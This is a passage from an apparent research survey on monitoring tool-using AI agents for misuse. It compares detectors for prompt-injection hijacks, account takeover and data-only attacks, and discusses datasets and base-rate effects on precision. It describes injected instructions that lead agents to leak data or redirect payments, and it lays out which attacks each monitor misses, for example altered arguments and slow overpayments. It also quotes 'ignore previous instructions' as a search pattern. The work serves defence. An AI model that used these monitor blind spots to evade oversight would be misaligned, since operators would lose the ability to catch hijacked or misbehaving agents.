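In May 2026, Zavrak tested how much of the evidence of an attack is in the content of tool calls. The main dataset, RAS-Eval, contains 605 normal and 3,797 attacked sessions. In most of the attacks, someone had altered both the arguments the agent sent and the results it received, for instance by replacing a file path or changing the outcome of a safety check. Zavrak used different tasks for training and testing because a random split inflates the scores.

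| Information used | Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names, a code number for the arguments, length of results | Graph neural network | 0.640 |
| Text of arguments and results | Graph neural network | 0.917 |
| Text of arguments and results | Neural network without a graph | 0.896 |
| Text of arguments and results | XGBoost, which combines many decision trees | 0.975 |

The content of the calls helped detection much more than the graph, which made very little difference. This is plausible because the attacks mostly changed what the calls contained rather than which tools were used. A monitor that logs only tool names and message sizes, perhaps for privacy reasons, would miss most of this evidence.

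In one test run, the graph network caught 21 of the 57 attacks that changed only the arguments (37%). It caught 87% of attacks that changed both the arguments and the results. Replacing one file name or identifier barely changes the embedding, so the altered call can look like ordinary variation. This is a serious weakness for detecting permission misuse, because a single wrong recipient or amount may be the only evidence.

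The high scores may also partly reflect the data. Eight models produced the normal sessions, but one model produced all the attacked ones, so a classifier could have learned that model's writing style. The best AUROC was only 0.784 on the ATBench collection, where most sessions contain two or three calls and the attacks are subtler.

Zavrak also tried training a network on normal sessions before showing it labelled ones, but this did not help it recognise attacks on RAS-Eval. With 10% of the labels, the network reached an AUROC of 0.686, compared with 0.800 for one trained only on labelled sessions. With all the labels, the two were almost equal.

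### Finding the step where a hijack begins

DriftNet is designed to detect whether an attack happened and where it started. It embeds the text of each step and adds four numbers about email addresses and web links in the arguments, such as whether a recipient is outside the user's known contacts. A Transformer, a neural network that processes each step in the context of all the others, then estimates the probability that the session was hijacked and labels each step as normal, the entry point of an injection, hijacked, or an injection that the agent resisted.

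In one training example, a banking agent looks up loan fees, and the result contains an instruction to send sensitive customer information to an outside address. The four numbers for this step are all zero because the agent has only read information. In the next step, the agent adds the address as a beneficiary, and the numbers for outside recipients rise. DriftNet learns to connect the two steps.

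Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested DriftNet on 1,722 synthetic sessions whose tasks did not appear in training. They compared it with a simple classifier that uses six features, such as the number of steps and suspicious keywords. The test included hard negatives, which are legitimate sessions that look like attacks.

| Type of session | Number | Flagged by simple classifier | Flagged by DriftNet |
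|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked to the end | 450 | 90.2% | 99.8% |
| Hijacked for one or two steps | 208 | 11.1% | 98.6% |
| Hijacked after a delay | 117 | 17.1% | 93.2% |
| Normal | 525 | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Injection resisted | 218 | 17.0% | 0.0% |
| Hard negative | 204 | 8.3% | 2.9% |

DriftNet also identified the exact entry point in 98.7% of hijacked sessions. That would help an operator decide which actions to undo and which source to stop trusting.

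These scores are probably much higher than DriftNet would achieve in a real company. One language model generated every session, and each session has an invented user with a name, an employer and contacts. A classifier that only looked up which kind of session each invented user usually appeared in would label 86.9% of the test sessions correctly, compared with 55% for always choosing the more common class. This shortcut can't explain how DriftNet finds the right step, but it may have helped DriftNet classify whole sessions. When Abbasi and colleagues rebuilt the design and tested it on AgentDojo, it did no better than guessing.

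DriftNet missed only 12 hijacked sessions. Nine of them may be mislabelled, because the supposed entry point contained no readable instruction. In 11 of the 12, the agent's harmful actions, such as freezing a bank card, involved no outside address, so DriftNet may be weaker against misuse that stays inside the company. It gave most of the 12 sessions a probability of attack close to zero, so lowering the threshold would not have helped.

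### Evidence from the operating system

Some misuse does not appear in the agent's tool calls. A compromised tool can return the expected result while copying a password file. To detect this, King and colleagues recorded system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system to open files, start other programs or use the network. Their dataset contains 4,047 sessions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and covers 17 kinds of attack.

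They first tested Falco, a widely used program that checks system calls against written rules. They adapted all of its default rules that they had the data for. Every session broke at least one rule, so Falco flagged every attack and every legitimate session. Counting how many different rules a session broke barely helped to tell the two apart, with an AUROC of 0.572.

Falco's rules are written for servers that do much the same thing all day, where starting a command shell is suspicious. Claude's command-line program starts a shell to run its tools, opens system files such as the list of user accounts, and writes hidden temporary files. The rule for detecting a shell being started matched 99.3% of normal sessions and 99.2% of malicious ones.

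Learned detectors ranked the sessions much better than Falco's default rules did from the same evidence. King and colleagues trained the detectors on labelled attacks from six families and tested them on a seventh, repeating this for each family. Each detector's average AUROC was between 0.733 and 0.922. The comparison is somewhat unfair to written rules, because nobody had adjusted Falco's defaults for agents. An operator could switch off the three rules that almost every session breaks, but King and colleagues did not test how well the remaining rules would do.

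The highest score, an AUROC of 0.922, also needs some caution because it came from a fine-tuned Llama model that could read the network addresses and temporary file names in each session. When King and colleagues hid these details in both training and testing, the model's AUROC fell to 0.759. The attacks sent data to addresses reserved for testing, which real attackers would not use, so the model may have learned to recognise features of the experiment.

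The order of system calls mattered much less than their totals. Four neural networks given the full stream of events, including the LSTM trained only on normal sessions, scored between 0.517 and 0.578. A language model given a short summary, mostly of counts, scored 0.836.

A fixed limit on one of these counts would still have missed most attacks, because malicious and normal sessions had the same median even on the counts that best distinguished them. The two groups differed only in roughly the highest tenth of values. A learned detector can combine such differences across several counts.

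System calls and the agent's own records also reveal different attacks. When a tool secretly copied passwords into a log, the detectors' average AUROC was 0.976 with system calls and 0.586 with the agent's records. When a reference document contained planted text, it was 0.703 with system calls and 0.906 with the agent's records. In these tests, the detectors had already seen each type of attack. Using both sources gave the best or nearly the best result for every type.

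A detector trained on one agent may need retraining when the software changes. King and colleagues tested their detectors on another model, running in a small program they had written. XGBoost still reached 0.842, but a detector called TabPFN fell to 0.662. TabPFN had relied on the number of temporary file paths, which was never zero in sessions with Claude's program but was zero in 57% of the new sessions.

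### When somebody else takes over the account

Shavit tested whether a behavioural detector could identify when an intruder had taken over an account, and compared its results with those of the intent-graph audit.

AgentDojo's recorded runs are only three to five calls long, so Shavit joined them into longer sessions. Each of 12 synthetic users had a typical mix of email, calendar, file and other tasks, and a typical working speed. A session contained 20 to 30 tasks and about 51 calls. Each user had 24 normal sessions for training, eight for validation and 20 for testing, plus 20 test sessions for each of three kinds of misuse:

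- In a sudden takeover, the user whose habits differed most took over partway through the session.
- In a gradual takeover, that user's tasks became steadily more common from 40% of the way through.
- In a hijack, recordings of prompt-injection attacks replaced one or two of the user's tasks.

Shavit tried two baselines for the Mahalanobis distance, one from the user's earlier sessions and one built up during the current session. The table shows the share of misuse calls each method flagged when set to flag 5% of normal calls.

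| Method | Sudden takeover | Gradual takeover | Hijack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict of the audit | 5.3% | 5.0% | 76.2% |
| Distance from earlier sessions | 24.2% | 12.8% | 7.2% |
| Distance from earlier sessions, including the audit's scores | 19.5% | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| Distance from the current session so far | 11.9% | 14.9% | 11.4% |

Flagging 5% of calls at random would also catch about 5% of the misuse, so the audit's verdict was useless against both kinds of takeover. It was by far the best method against hijacks, however.

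The audit bases its plan on the current request, whoever makes it. If an intruder asks the assistant to forward files, the plan includes forwarding files, and every call fits it. A planted instruction doesn't change the plan, so the calls it causes stand out.

The behavioural detector has no information about the request. It compares the last 20 events with the user's habits, so one injected email changes the share of mail calls by only five percentage points. An intruder who keeps working changes the mix of tools, arguments and timing much more, but the detector needs time to measure this. In sessions of about 20 calls, the version that built its baseline during the session did little better than guessing.

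Contrary to Shavit's hopes, adding the audit's scores to the behavioural vector made detection of both kinds of takeover worse, because those scores contain no information about who is asking. A company that wants protection against both problems should therefore keep the two alarms separate. Shavit suggests that a plan based on each user's permanent role might recognise an intruder, but did not test this.

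Even in the best result against a takeover, the detector flagged only 24.2% of the intruder's calls, which is too few to justify an alarm on every flagged call. At a 5% false positive rate, an average normal session of 51 calls would produce two or three false alarms. Looking at several calls together might work better. In the sudden takeover, an intruder made about 25 calls per session, and the detector would flag about six of them, compared with one or two in 25 normal calls. But the 20-event windows overlap, so false alarms probably come in clusters too, and Shavit did not report results for whole sessions.

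Real intruders could be easier to catch than the synthetic users, who were fairly similar because they all drew on the same 40 tasks. An outsider looking for passwords or bank details might stand out more. However, a careful intruder could study the user's habits and copy them to avoid detection.

### The three cases under statistical detectors

In case A, the assistant reads 400 files in one minute, or one every 0.15 seconds. After three seconds, the last 20 events are all file reads. If reads normally make up 40% of the employee's calls, with a standard deviation of 10 points, this is six standard deviations above average, so the Mahalanobis distance is very large. The alarm would sound slightly before the fixed limit of 30 reads takes effect, but it wouldn't stop the reading. The alarm would also sound if the employee had asked for an index of the archive. A detector like Skynet could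 learn indexing as one of several normal patterns, but it might then accept a hijacked session that reads the same files.

A sequence model could miss case A. After a long run of file reads, another read is the most likely next call. If the model gives it a probability of 0.95, the surprise score for that read is only 0.05, so the loop looks more normal than ordinary work. DriftNet is also a poor fit, because it was trained on sessions of 3 to 11 steps and is designed for at most 64.

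In case B, the assistant emails a confidential file to an outside address. One email barely changes the mix of tools, so the Mahalanobis distance stays small. A sequence model might assign the email a low probability if the employee rarely sends mail after opening a confidential file, but it would assign an equally low probability to an email to the outside lawyer. A detector that reads the content has a better chance, especially if the planted instruction is also in the trace. DriftNet's check for unknown recipients would help separate an attacker from a lawyer already in the employee's contacts, but a new lawyer would still look suspicious.

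In case C, the assistant pays $1,020 on a $1,000 invoice every day for a month. The tools, their order and their timing are normal, and the embeddings of the two amounts are probably almost identical. WADE's stated scope excludes attacks that change only the data, and Zavrak's low recall for altered arguments suggests the same weakness.

A detector could catch case C if its designer included the ratio of each payment to its invoice and combined the results over several days. If this ratio normally averages 1.00, with a standard deviation of 0.01 due to small fees and discounts, a single payment of $1,020 on a $1,000 invoice is two standard deviations too high. Deviations of that size are common enough that alarms for them would be a nuisance. But random variations tend to cancel out over time, while the inflated payments are all too high. The average ratio over $n$ days is therefore $2\sqrt{n}$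 of its own standard deviations too high, which reaches four after four days, when the company has lost $80. A supplier that starts charging a legitimate 2% fee would set off the same alarm.

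## Where data on normal use and misuse comes from

A detector needs records of ordinary work to learn what is normal, and its operator needs examples of misuse to measure how much the detector catches. This data can come from a staging period before the agent's release, from benchmarks, from a language model that invents sessions, or from production logs. Production logs are the most realistic source, but they seldom have labels showing which sessions contain misuse. Benchmarks and invented sessions are labeled because researchers put the misuse there themselves.

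### Staging periods

A staging period like AgentGuardian's would give a company records of its own folders, suppliers and mail addresses, which no public dataset can provide. These records are less reliable for learning how often people use each tool, because people may use a new assistant differently once they depend on it. A two-week trial in March would also miss seasonal work such as year-end accounts.

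If nobody misuses the agent during staging, the operator can estimate the false positive rate from the records but needs staged attacks to estimate recall.

### Benchmark logs and short sessions

AgentDojo's recorded runs are useful for testing rules based on a task, because every session starts with a clear request and ordinary code checks whether the attacker reached the goal. The runs are only three to five calls long, which makes them much less useful for learning a user's habits.

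Suppose that file reads make up 40% of an employee's calls, and that each call is independent of the others. In a session of $n$ calls, the share of reads then has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{n}}.$$

This is 24 percentage points for four calls and 7 points for 51 calls, the average length of the sessions that Shavit made by joining AgentDojo runs. About 13% of four-call sessions would contain no file reads by chance, so we can learn almost nothing from their absence. That chance falls to about one in 27,000 for a session of 20 calls. Real calls depend on one another, which changes these figures, but four calls are still too few to show a habit.

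Collecting more short runs makes the average more precise, but it doesn't make each new session easier to judge. AgentDojo's tasks are also separate exercises, so they don't show an employee's usual pace of work, such as 20 tasks a week.

### AgentDrift's synthetic traces

Labelling sessions by hand is slow. In one project, experts spent about 85 hours on 184 logs of failed agent sessions, or 28 minutes per log. In *AgentDrift*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (September 2026) present a dataset of 12,536 sessions, which would take almost 5,800 hours to label at that pace. They avoided most of this work by having a language model write the sessions together with their labels.

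The model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote each session in a single response, including the agent's reasoning, the tool calls, their results and a label for every step. No real tool ran. The sessions cover email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical work, and use 103 tools.

| Type of session | Number | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4,000 | The agent completes the user's task |
| Hijacked to the end | 3,136 | Every step after the injection serves the attacker |
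| Hijacked for one or two steps | 1,500 | The agent notices the mistake and returns to the task |
| Hijacked after a delay | 900 | The agent carries on with the task, then takes one step for the attacker |
| Injection resisted | 1,500 | The agent reads the planted instruction and refuses it |
| Hard negative | 1,500 | Legitimate work looks like an attack |

AgentDrift's sessions contain 71,024 steps in total, each with one of the four labels that DriftNet uses. These labels make AgentDrift useful for training a detector to find where an attack began. However, its sessions average only 5.7 steps, which makes them almost as unsuitable for a behavioural baseline as AgentDojo's.

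A program checked the structure of each candidate session and rejected 3,364 of 15,900, usually because they used a tool that didn't exist in that area of work. Almost two-thirds of the rejections were attempts at full hijacks in banking. The model kept writing sessions in which the agent forwarded data by email, but the banking agent has no tool for sending messages. Only 256 of the planned 720 sessions of this type passed the check.

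Pinjari and Saint-Germain prompted a model to generate six kinds of attack, including stealing data and directly damaging something, but many of the results seem to follow one pattern. An outside recipient appeared in the hijacked steps of 57% of the data-stealing sessions and 50% of the direct-damage sessions. AgentDrift therefore offers less variety of misuse than its six categories suggest. One category, correct tools called with corrupted arguments, could include a single inflated payment, but none covers a small overpayment repeated daily for a month, as in case C.

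### Hard negatives that fooled the checking model

In one hard negative, a user asks the agent to summarize some project emails and send the summary to two colleagues. One email contains a request to forward a document to an audit address, and the summary includes a $5,000 payment to a supplier. Both details look suspicious, but the audit address belongs to the user's company and the summary goes only to the colleagues the user named.

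Pinjari and Saint-Germain asked the same Llama model to check every finished session. It rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 hard negatives, often for containing "suspicious content", although it had written them under instructions to keep the work legitimate. It also approved only 3.6% of the full hijacks. Some rejections were for the order of the labels, which a separate program had confirmed was correct in every session.

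Pinjari and Saint-Germain therefore ignored these verdicts, reviewed 1,200 sessions by hand, and found 99.6% of the labels correct. Manual checks had mattered even more earlier, when a first draft of the instructions produced correct labels for fewer than one in ten attacked sessions.

A company that used a model like this to label its own logs would train its detector to block ordinary work. Llama 3.3 was released in 2024, and a newer model might do much better, but the company would still need people to check a sample of the model's labels.

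The hard negatives also include few examples of a common source of false alarms, legitimate email to people outside the user's organisation. Their instructions called for internal recipients, and only about 10% involve an outside address. A detector could therefore do well on them and still flag every legitimate email to a new lawyer, as in case B. Pinjari and Saint-Germain plan to add legitimate requests to send data outside the company.

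### Accidental clues in synthetic data

Synthetic sessions can contain patterns that reveal their labels, which a detector could learn without learning anything about misuse. In AgentDrift, 28.9% of the planted instructions name an address at the same invented domain, ext-audit.com, and 75.3% of hard negatives mention $5,000. The planted instructions almost always arrive at the second or third step.

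A scheduling mistake made the invented users a larger clue to whether a session was attacked, as they were in DriftNet's test. All types of session were supposed to share the same users, but the program started several generating jobs at once, and in four of the five areas of work many of these jobs created their own users. Most users in those four areas therefore appear in only one type of session, and looking up the user correctly classifies 93% to 98% of test sessions as attacked or not. In email, where all the jobs shared one set of users, the same lookup is correct only 47.7% of the time.

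Researchers can replace the names with neutral labels or put all of a user's sessions in either the training set or the test set. These measures don't remove the style of the single model that wrote the whole dataset. AgentDrift contains no records of real agents, and nobody has yet shown that a detector trained on it works on real agents.

A more controlled approach is to write a program that simulates a workplace, as *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* does for a company's security logs. The program adds legitimate events that resemble attacks, such as emergency access during an outage, the launch of a new service or the installation of unfamiliar software. It gives each its own label, so an operator can trace every false alarm to a cause. It can also change one condition at a time, for example by simulating a holiday or deleting the identifiers that link a person's actions.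 An agent dataset built this way could show whether indexing an archive or paying a new supplier causes more false alarms, but it would cover only events its designer had thought of.

### Production logs and what companies know about normal use

Real work is much less regular than most test data. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined detectors that learn how programs normally use files and network connections. In a widely used dataset from a US military research exercise, earlier records accounted for more than four-fifths of the activity of over 96% of programs. On a real computer, this was true of only about 65% of programs, and about 20% did nothing that appeared in the earlier records.

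These are ordinary computer programs, and an agent's work probably varies at least as much.

Many companies have yet to establish what is normal for their agents. *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a November survey of security professionals by Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural security software. Only about half had baselines for agents, compared with 76.2% for user sign-ins. Nearly half said their organisations were not at all effective at establishing and maintaining baselines for agents, while about two in five said they were very or extremely effective.

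The answers are hard to reconcile. About 72% of respondents also said they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from software accounts, including agents, than from people. The survey measured how confident respondents were rather than how well they detected such behaviour, and its sponsor benefits if companies worry about the problem. In the same survey, 43% said agents would be their main investment in behavioural monitoring over the next two years.

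### Misuse in the supposedly clean records

People who train detectors on production logs usually assume that the logs contain little or no misuse. Xiao and colleagues found that attackers may enter a computer before anyone installs a detector, so the detector learns some of their activity as normal. On two real attacks, the five detectors they tested had average AUROCs of only 0.61 and 0.57. Misuse in the training data is one possible reason, but the attackers may also have hidden their activity better than those in older test data.

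Unnoticed misuse in past sessions can lead a company to set a detector's threshold too high, even if the detector scores every misuse session above every normal one. Suppose 20 of a company's 1,000 past sessions contain unnoticed misuse, and the detector gives those 20 the highest scores. The company assumes all the sessions are clean and sets the threshold so that 1% of them exceed it. Only ten of the 20 misuse sessions exceed the threshold, so the detector would miss about half of similar misuse in future.

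Discarding rare events from the records removes some one-off attacks, along with rare but legitimate work. It doesn't remove the inflated payments in case C, because they happen every day. Comparing past payments with invoices from an independent source would work better.

### Rare work, new tools and new models

Legitimate work can be too rare to appear in the records. A healthcare security leader quoted by Pogorelec described authorised users who sign in several times in three months and then stay away for six months or a year. An alarm for anyone returning after a long absence would flag them every time. On computers where activity changed often, three of the five detectors that Xiao and colleagues tested flagged more than 23% of legitimate activity. A correction the researchers developed reduced the false positive rate from about 25% to about 10%, which is still far too high to block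 activity automatically.

A new tool has no history. A learned list of permitted tools blocks it, while a detector that uses text may treat it like an older tool with a similar description. Neither result depends on whether the tool is safe. A handwritten policy can cover the new tool until enough records exist. AgentDrift is of little use for studying this problem because all its sessions use tools from the same fixed set.

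Replacing the agent's underlying model can change what is normal even if the users and tools stay the same. The new model may search more often before opening a file, or pass longer arguments to its tools. Judging by the customer service map that Cho and colleagues built, the order of calls may change little. Other measurements are less stable, such as the number of temporary files that King and colleagues counted. Before switching models, a company could run the new one on a fixed set of past tasks and compare its traces with the old model's. It would have to do this in a test environment so that the agent doesn't repeat actions such as paying invoices.

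### Disagreement over what counts as misuse

Several existing datasets label a session safe if the agent reads a planted instruction and ignores it, while AgentDrift gives such sessions a separate label. The distinction matters to an operator, who would want to remove the planted text but has no reason to stop the agent.

It is hard to decide how far a hijack must go before it counts as misuse. In WASP, a benchmark for web agents that Pinjari and Saint-Germain discuss, attacks diverted agents from the user's task in 17–86% of cases but achieved the attacker's full goal in at most 16%. Counting only completed attacks would label many diverted sessions as safe.

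Whether an action counts as misuse is even more debatable when there is no attacker, as the false tip to the Philadelphia police showed. A dataset could include each reviewer's verdict and reasons instead of a single label. Where reviewers often disagree, a detector's errors may be partly due to ambiguous labels.

### Private content in arguments

The arguments of tool calls can contain customers' names, bank details and the text of private emails, so companies have good reasons not to share them. But removing the content would remove much of the evidence, as Zavrak's tests showed.

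Pinjari and Saint-Germain recommend a method for hiding AgentDrift's invented users that could also help here. It replaces names and addresses with labels that show their relationship to the user, such as "known contact" or "address outside the company". In case B, the trace would still show that a confidential file went to an unknown outside address. For case C, a company could multiply every amount by the same secret number, which hides the sums but keeps the ratio between a payment and its invoice. Free text is harder to protect, because an email can identify someone without naming them.

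### Starting without any history

A new agent has no past sessions to learn from, which is known as the cold-start problem. Du and colleagues tested whether RATION, which learns lists of tools and limits on activity from similar tasks, could learn from sessions based on invented requests instead. They gave GPT-5.4 descriptions of the tools and the working environment and asked it to write user requests. A program removed duplicates, requests that referred to nonexistent tools or records, and requests whose expected calls failed. The agent then carried out the remaining requests, and RATION learned from those sessions.

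| Benchmark | Attack success, past tasks | Attack success, invented requests | Benign utility, past tasks | Benign utility, invented requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTap (telecom) | 6.4% | 7.3% | 72.7% | 69.1% |
| AgentDyn | 1.4% | 1.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| AgentDojo | 0.0% | 0.1% | 83.6% | 84.3% |
| Agent Security Bench | 0.0% | 0.0% | 80.0% | 48.3% |

The invented requests barely affected security, probably because most of RATION's protection comes from restrictions in the user's own request, which need no history. But on Agent Security Bench, which simulates jobs such as legal consultant and system administrator, the agent completed far fewer tasks, a drop much too large to be chance. The invented requests may never have used some of the tools that the real tasks needed, in which case RATION would have blocked those tools. On AgentDyn, the agent completed about six fewer tasks out of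 60, which could be noise.

The "past tasks" in this comparison were also attack-free benchmark runs. They came from the same benchmark as the test tasks, so they may have been a better guide than a real company's records would be.

### How many records are enough

Research on other kinds of detector gives a rough idea of what more data can achieve. *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* (2026) tested a program that guesses from encrypted traffic whether someone is visiting a monitored website. Increasing the examples of traffic to unmonitored sites from 2,000 to 20,000 cut the false positive rate from about 0.8% to 0.2%, with recall fixed at 90%. If there were 100 visits to unmonitored sites for every visit to a monitored one, this would raise precision from about 53% to 80%.

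Adding more records of normal use improves a detector only up to a point. *CLIProv* (2025) describes a detector that learned to find attacks in computer logs from both normal and attack records. It had more false positives on two datasets when trained with only a quarter of the normal records, but with three-quarters it did about as well as with all of them.

These figures can't set a target for agents, because website visits and computer logs vary in different ways than an assistant's work does. Variety matters as well as volume, since a thousand sessions of one employee reading mail contain no information about how another pays invoices.

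More varied training records can make misuse harder to detect. When Xiao and colleagues trained five detectors on records from a real user's computer instead of a newly installed one, AUROC fell for four of them. Recall for one detector, Kairos, dropped from 95% to 38%. They attribute the decline to ordinary downloads and network connections in the user's records, which made the attacker's similar actions look normal. The records also came from a different machine from the one under attack, which may explain part of the decline. The same problem could arise with an office assistant that has written to hundreds of outside addresses over a year, because a message to one more would look normal to a detector.

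### What a useful production dataset would record

Pinjari and Saint-Germain compare AgentDrift with 15 other benchmarks and collections of traces, and describe none of them as a record of agents' ordinary work at a company. A public dataset of such work would need to include more than a list of tool calls.

| Information | Why a detector or its tester needs it |
|---|---|
| The user's request and job | In case A, 400 file reads are legitimate if the employee asked for an index |
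| The time, arguments and result of every call | Both the pace and the content of calls can reveal misuse |
| Whether each file is confidential and each recipient is known | In case B, this is most of the evidence |
| Links between sessions, and between payments and invoices | In case C, the loss builds up over a month |
| The agent, its model version and its available tools | A change in behaviour may follow an update |
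| Refused calls and human approvals | An approval can help explain an unusual call |
| Reviewers' verdicts and reasons | Users of the data can apply their own definition of misuse |

A security team may see network traffic without being able to tell which agent caused it, especially if another process created the agent for a single job. One security chief quoted by Pogorelec gave the example of AI activity that lasts 30 seconds on a virtual machine. Each record therefore also needs to identify the process or agent that started the session.

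The dataset should cover the same users over several consecutive months, so that it includes monthly tasks and changes of tools. Publishing only the interesting sessions would make misuse look far too common and omit the routine sessions needed to count false alarms.

Even a large dataset might contain few real cases of misuse. If one session in 1,000 involved misuse, 10,000 sessions would include about ten cases. A detector that caught eight of the ten would have a recall of 80%, but with a 95% confidence interval from 44% to 97%. The publisher would therefore need to add a separate set of staged attacks to measure recall, and keep the ordinary sessions unchanged to measure false alarms.

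## How detectors are tested and why good scores can mislead

Several of the detectors described so far caught more than 90% of misuse in tests, but misuse in those tests was about as common as ordinary work. In October 2026, Abbasi and colleagues published an audit of eleven evaluations of detectors that read agents' traces. In the test sets that mixed normal sessions with attacks or other anomalies, between 16% and 86% of sessions were abnormal. The share was about half for TraceAegis, 45% for DriftNet and 86% for Zavrak's main dataset.

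None of the eleven evaluations varied this share to see how the detector would perform if attacks were rarer. Six did not test the detector on a second benchmark or data source, and only one included attackers who adapt to the detector. The audit relied on targeted searches, so it may have missed better evaluations.

Abbasi and colleagues then ran their own tests, training several simple detectors on AgentDrift, the synthetic dataset by Pinjari and Saint-Germain. They set each threshold so that the detector flagged 80% of the attacked sessions in the training data, and did not adjust it after seeing the test results. Researchers who choose the best threshold afterwards use information that an operator will not have.

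### When misuse is rare

Suppose a company has $N$ sessions, and a fraction $\pi$ of them contain misuse. A detector with recall $R$ flags $\pi R N$ of the misuse sessions. If its false positive rate is $F$, it also flags $(1-\pi)FN$ legitimate sessions. Precision is the share of flagged sessions that contain misuse, and $N$ cancels out:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

One of the detectors was a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature of a session by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Its features were the number of calls to each tool and ten measures of behaviour, such as the length of the session. It had an AUROC of 0.879, a recall of 0.771 and a false positive rate of 0.192. If 2% of sessions contain misuse, its precision is

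$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.771}{0.02 \times 0.771 + 0.98 \times 0.192} = \frac{0.0154}{0.0154 + 0.1882} = 0.076.$$

That is about 12 false alarms for every true one. The table applies the same recall and false positive rate to 1,000 sessions with different amounts of misuse.

| Sessions with misuse | Misuse sessions flagged | Legitimate sessions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 386 | 96 | 80% |
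| 10% | 77 | 173 | 31% |
| 2% | 15 | 188 | 7.6% |
| 1% | 8 | 190 | 3.9% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 192 | 0.4% |

About half of the sessions in the AgentDrift test set contain attacks, so precision measured on it would be close to 80%. The AUROC is 0.879 in every row because it doesn't depend on how common misuse is.

Detectors with similar AUROCs can also differ greatly in precision. A GRU (gated recurrent unit), a small neural network that reads the calls in order, had an AUROC of 0.936. Its recall of 0.682 was lower than the logistic regression's, but its false positive rate was only 0.045. At 2% misuse, its precision was therefore 24%, three times that of the logistic regression.

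By the same formula, the false positive rate $F$ must be $\pi R/(1-\pi)$ for half of all alarms to be real. With a recall of 0.771, this is 1.6% if 2% of sessions contain misuse, and 0.08% if 0.1% do. Raising recall helps much less than lowering $F$. If the logistic regression caught every attack with the same $F$, its precision at 2% misuse would rise only from 7.6% to 9.6%.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. The requirement is this strict because the detector judges each log record separately. A detector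 that judges whole agent sessions has far fewer chances to raise a false alarm.

### How rare misuse might be

The 2% figure is not an estimate of how much misuse companies face. Abbasi and colleagues tried values from 1% to 10%, and the size of their test set determined the lower end.

Evidence from the open web suggests the true figure could be much lower for some agents. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and found planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. They also had 13 language models summarise such pages. The models followed the instructions in at most 8% of trials, depending on the model and the format of the page. Many of the instructions were harmless, and the most common was to return random numbers.

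These figures probably understate the risk to an office assistant. The search covered only 3,963 known phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", so it would miss an attack written in more natural language. An attacker can also email a particular company instead of waiting for an agent to visit a web page. An agent can also exceed its task or get stuck in a loop without any planted instruction. Since nobody knows how common misuse is, a study should report precision at several assumed rates.

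### The choice of legitimate sessions

A false positive rate is an average over many kinds of legitimate session, and some are much harder than others. The logistic regression flagged 11.8% of AgentDrift's ordinary sessions but 38.7% of its hard negatives. One kind of hard negative, according to Pinjari and Saint-Germain, involves a security-warning email that the agent has to deal with as part of its job. If hard negatives make up a fraction $h$ of the legitimate sessions, the overall rate is

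$$F = 0.118(1-h) + 0.387h.$$

Hard negatives make up 27% of the legitimate sessions in the test set, which gives the false positive rate of about 0.19 and, at 2% misuse, a precision of 7.6%. At the same misuse rate, precision would be 11.7% with no hard negatives and 3.9% with only hard negatives. The share of hard negatives can therefore change precision threefold, even if the detector and the amount of misuse stay the same.

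The 27% share of hard negatives in AgentDrift was a design choice, while a real company's share depends on the work it does. An assistant in a legal department that sends confidential drafts to outside lawyers all day would produce many more legitimate but suspicious-looking sessions than one that schedules meetings. A published false positive rate is therefore of little use unless the study gives separate rates for ordinary sessions and hard negatives.

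Failed attacks also complicate the count. The logistic regression flagged 21.8% of sessions in which the agent read a planted instruction but did not follow it. Abbasi and colleagues scored these sessions separately, which seems right because an operator may still want to know about the planted text.

### New tasks

A test can also be too easy because the detector has already seen the same tasks in training. This happens when researchers split sessions at random, since runs of the same task then end up in both the training and test sets. Zavrak measured the effect on RAS-Eval, which contains many sessions for each of its 80 tasks.

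| Information used | AUROC, random split | AUROC, unseen tasks | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool names, a code number for the arguments, length of results | 0.898 | 0.640 | 26 points |
| Text of arguments and results | 0.992 | 0.891 | 10 points |

Different tasks in RAS-Eval use different tools, so a detector can recognise a task from its tool names. For example, if most of the training sessions for one database task contained attacks, the detector could score well by flagging every later session of that task, but this would not help it detect attacks in new tasks.

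In tests by Abbasi and colleagues, new tasks made almost no difference to detector performance, but new tools were a much bigger problem. All the tasks in each of AgentDrift's five areas of work share the same tools, so a new task in one of those areas doesn't introduce any new tools.

### New tools

Tool coverage is the share of tool calls in a test that use a tool found in the detector's training data. To measure its effect, Abbasi and colleagues hid a random selection of AgentDrift's 103 tool names from the detectors during testing and changed nothing else about the sessions. They included a second logistic regression that used only the ten measures of behaviour and no tool names.

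| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False positive rate, all known | False positive rate, none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
| Logistic regression, behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
| GRU | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 74% |
| GRU trained with some names hidden | 0.943 | 0.794 | 5–7% | 5–7% |

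When every tool was known, the ordinary GRU was the best of the three original detectors and the behaviour-only regression was the worst. The order gradually reversed as coverage fell to the point where no tools were known. At 78% coverage, the regression with tool counts had an AUROC of 0.853, ahead of the behaviour-only version at 0.830. At 48% coverage, it had fallen to 0.825 and the two were practically tied. The GRU dropped below the regression with tool counts between these two levels. A company that chose its detector from a test with familiar tools could therefore have the wrong one after replacing about half of its tools.

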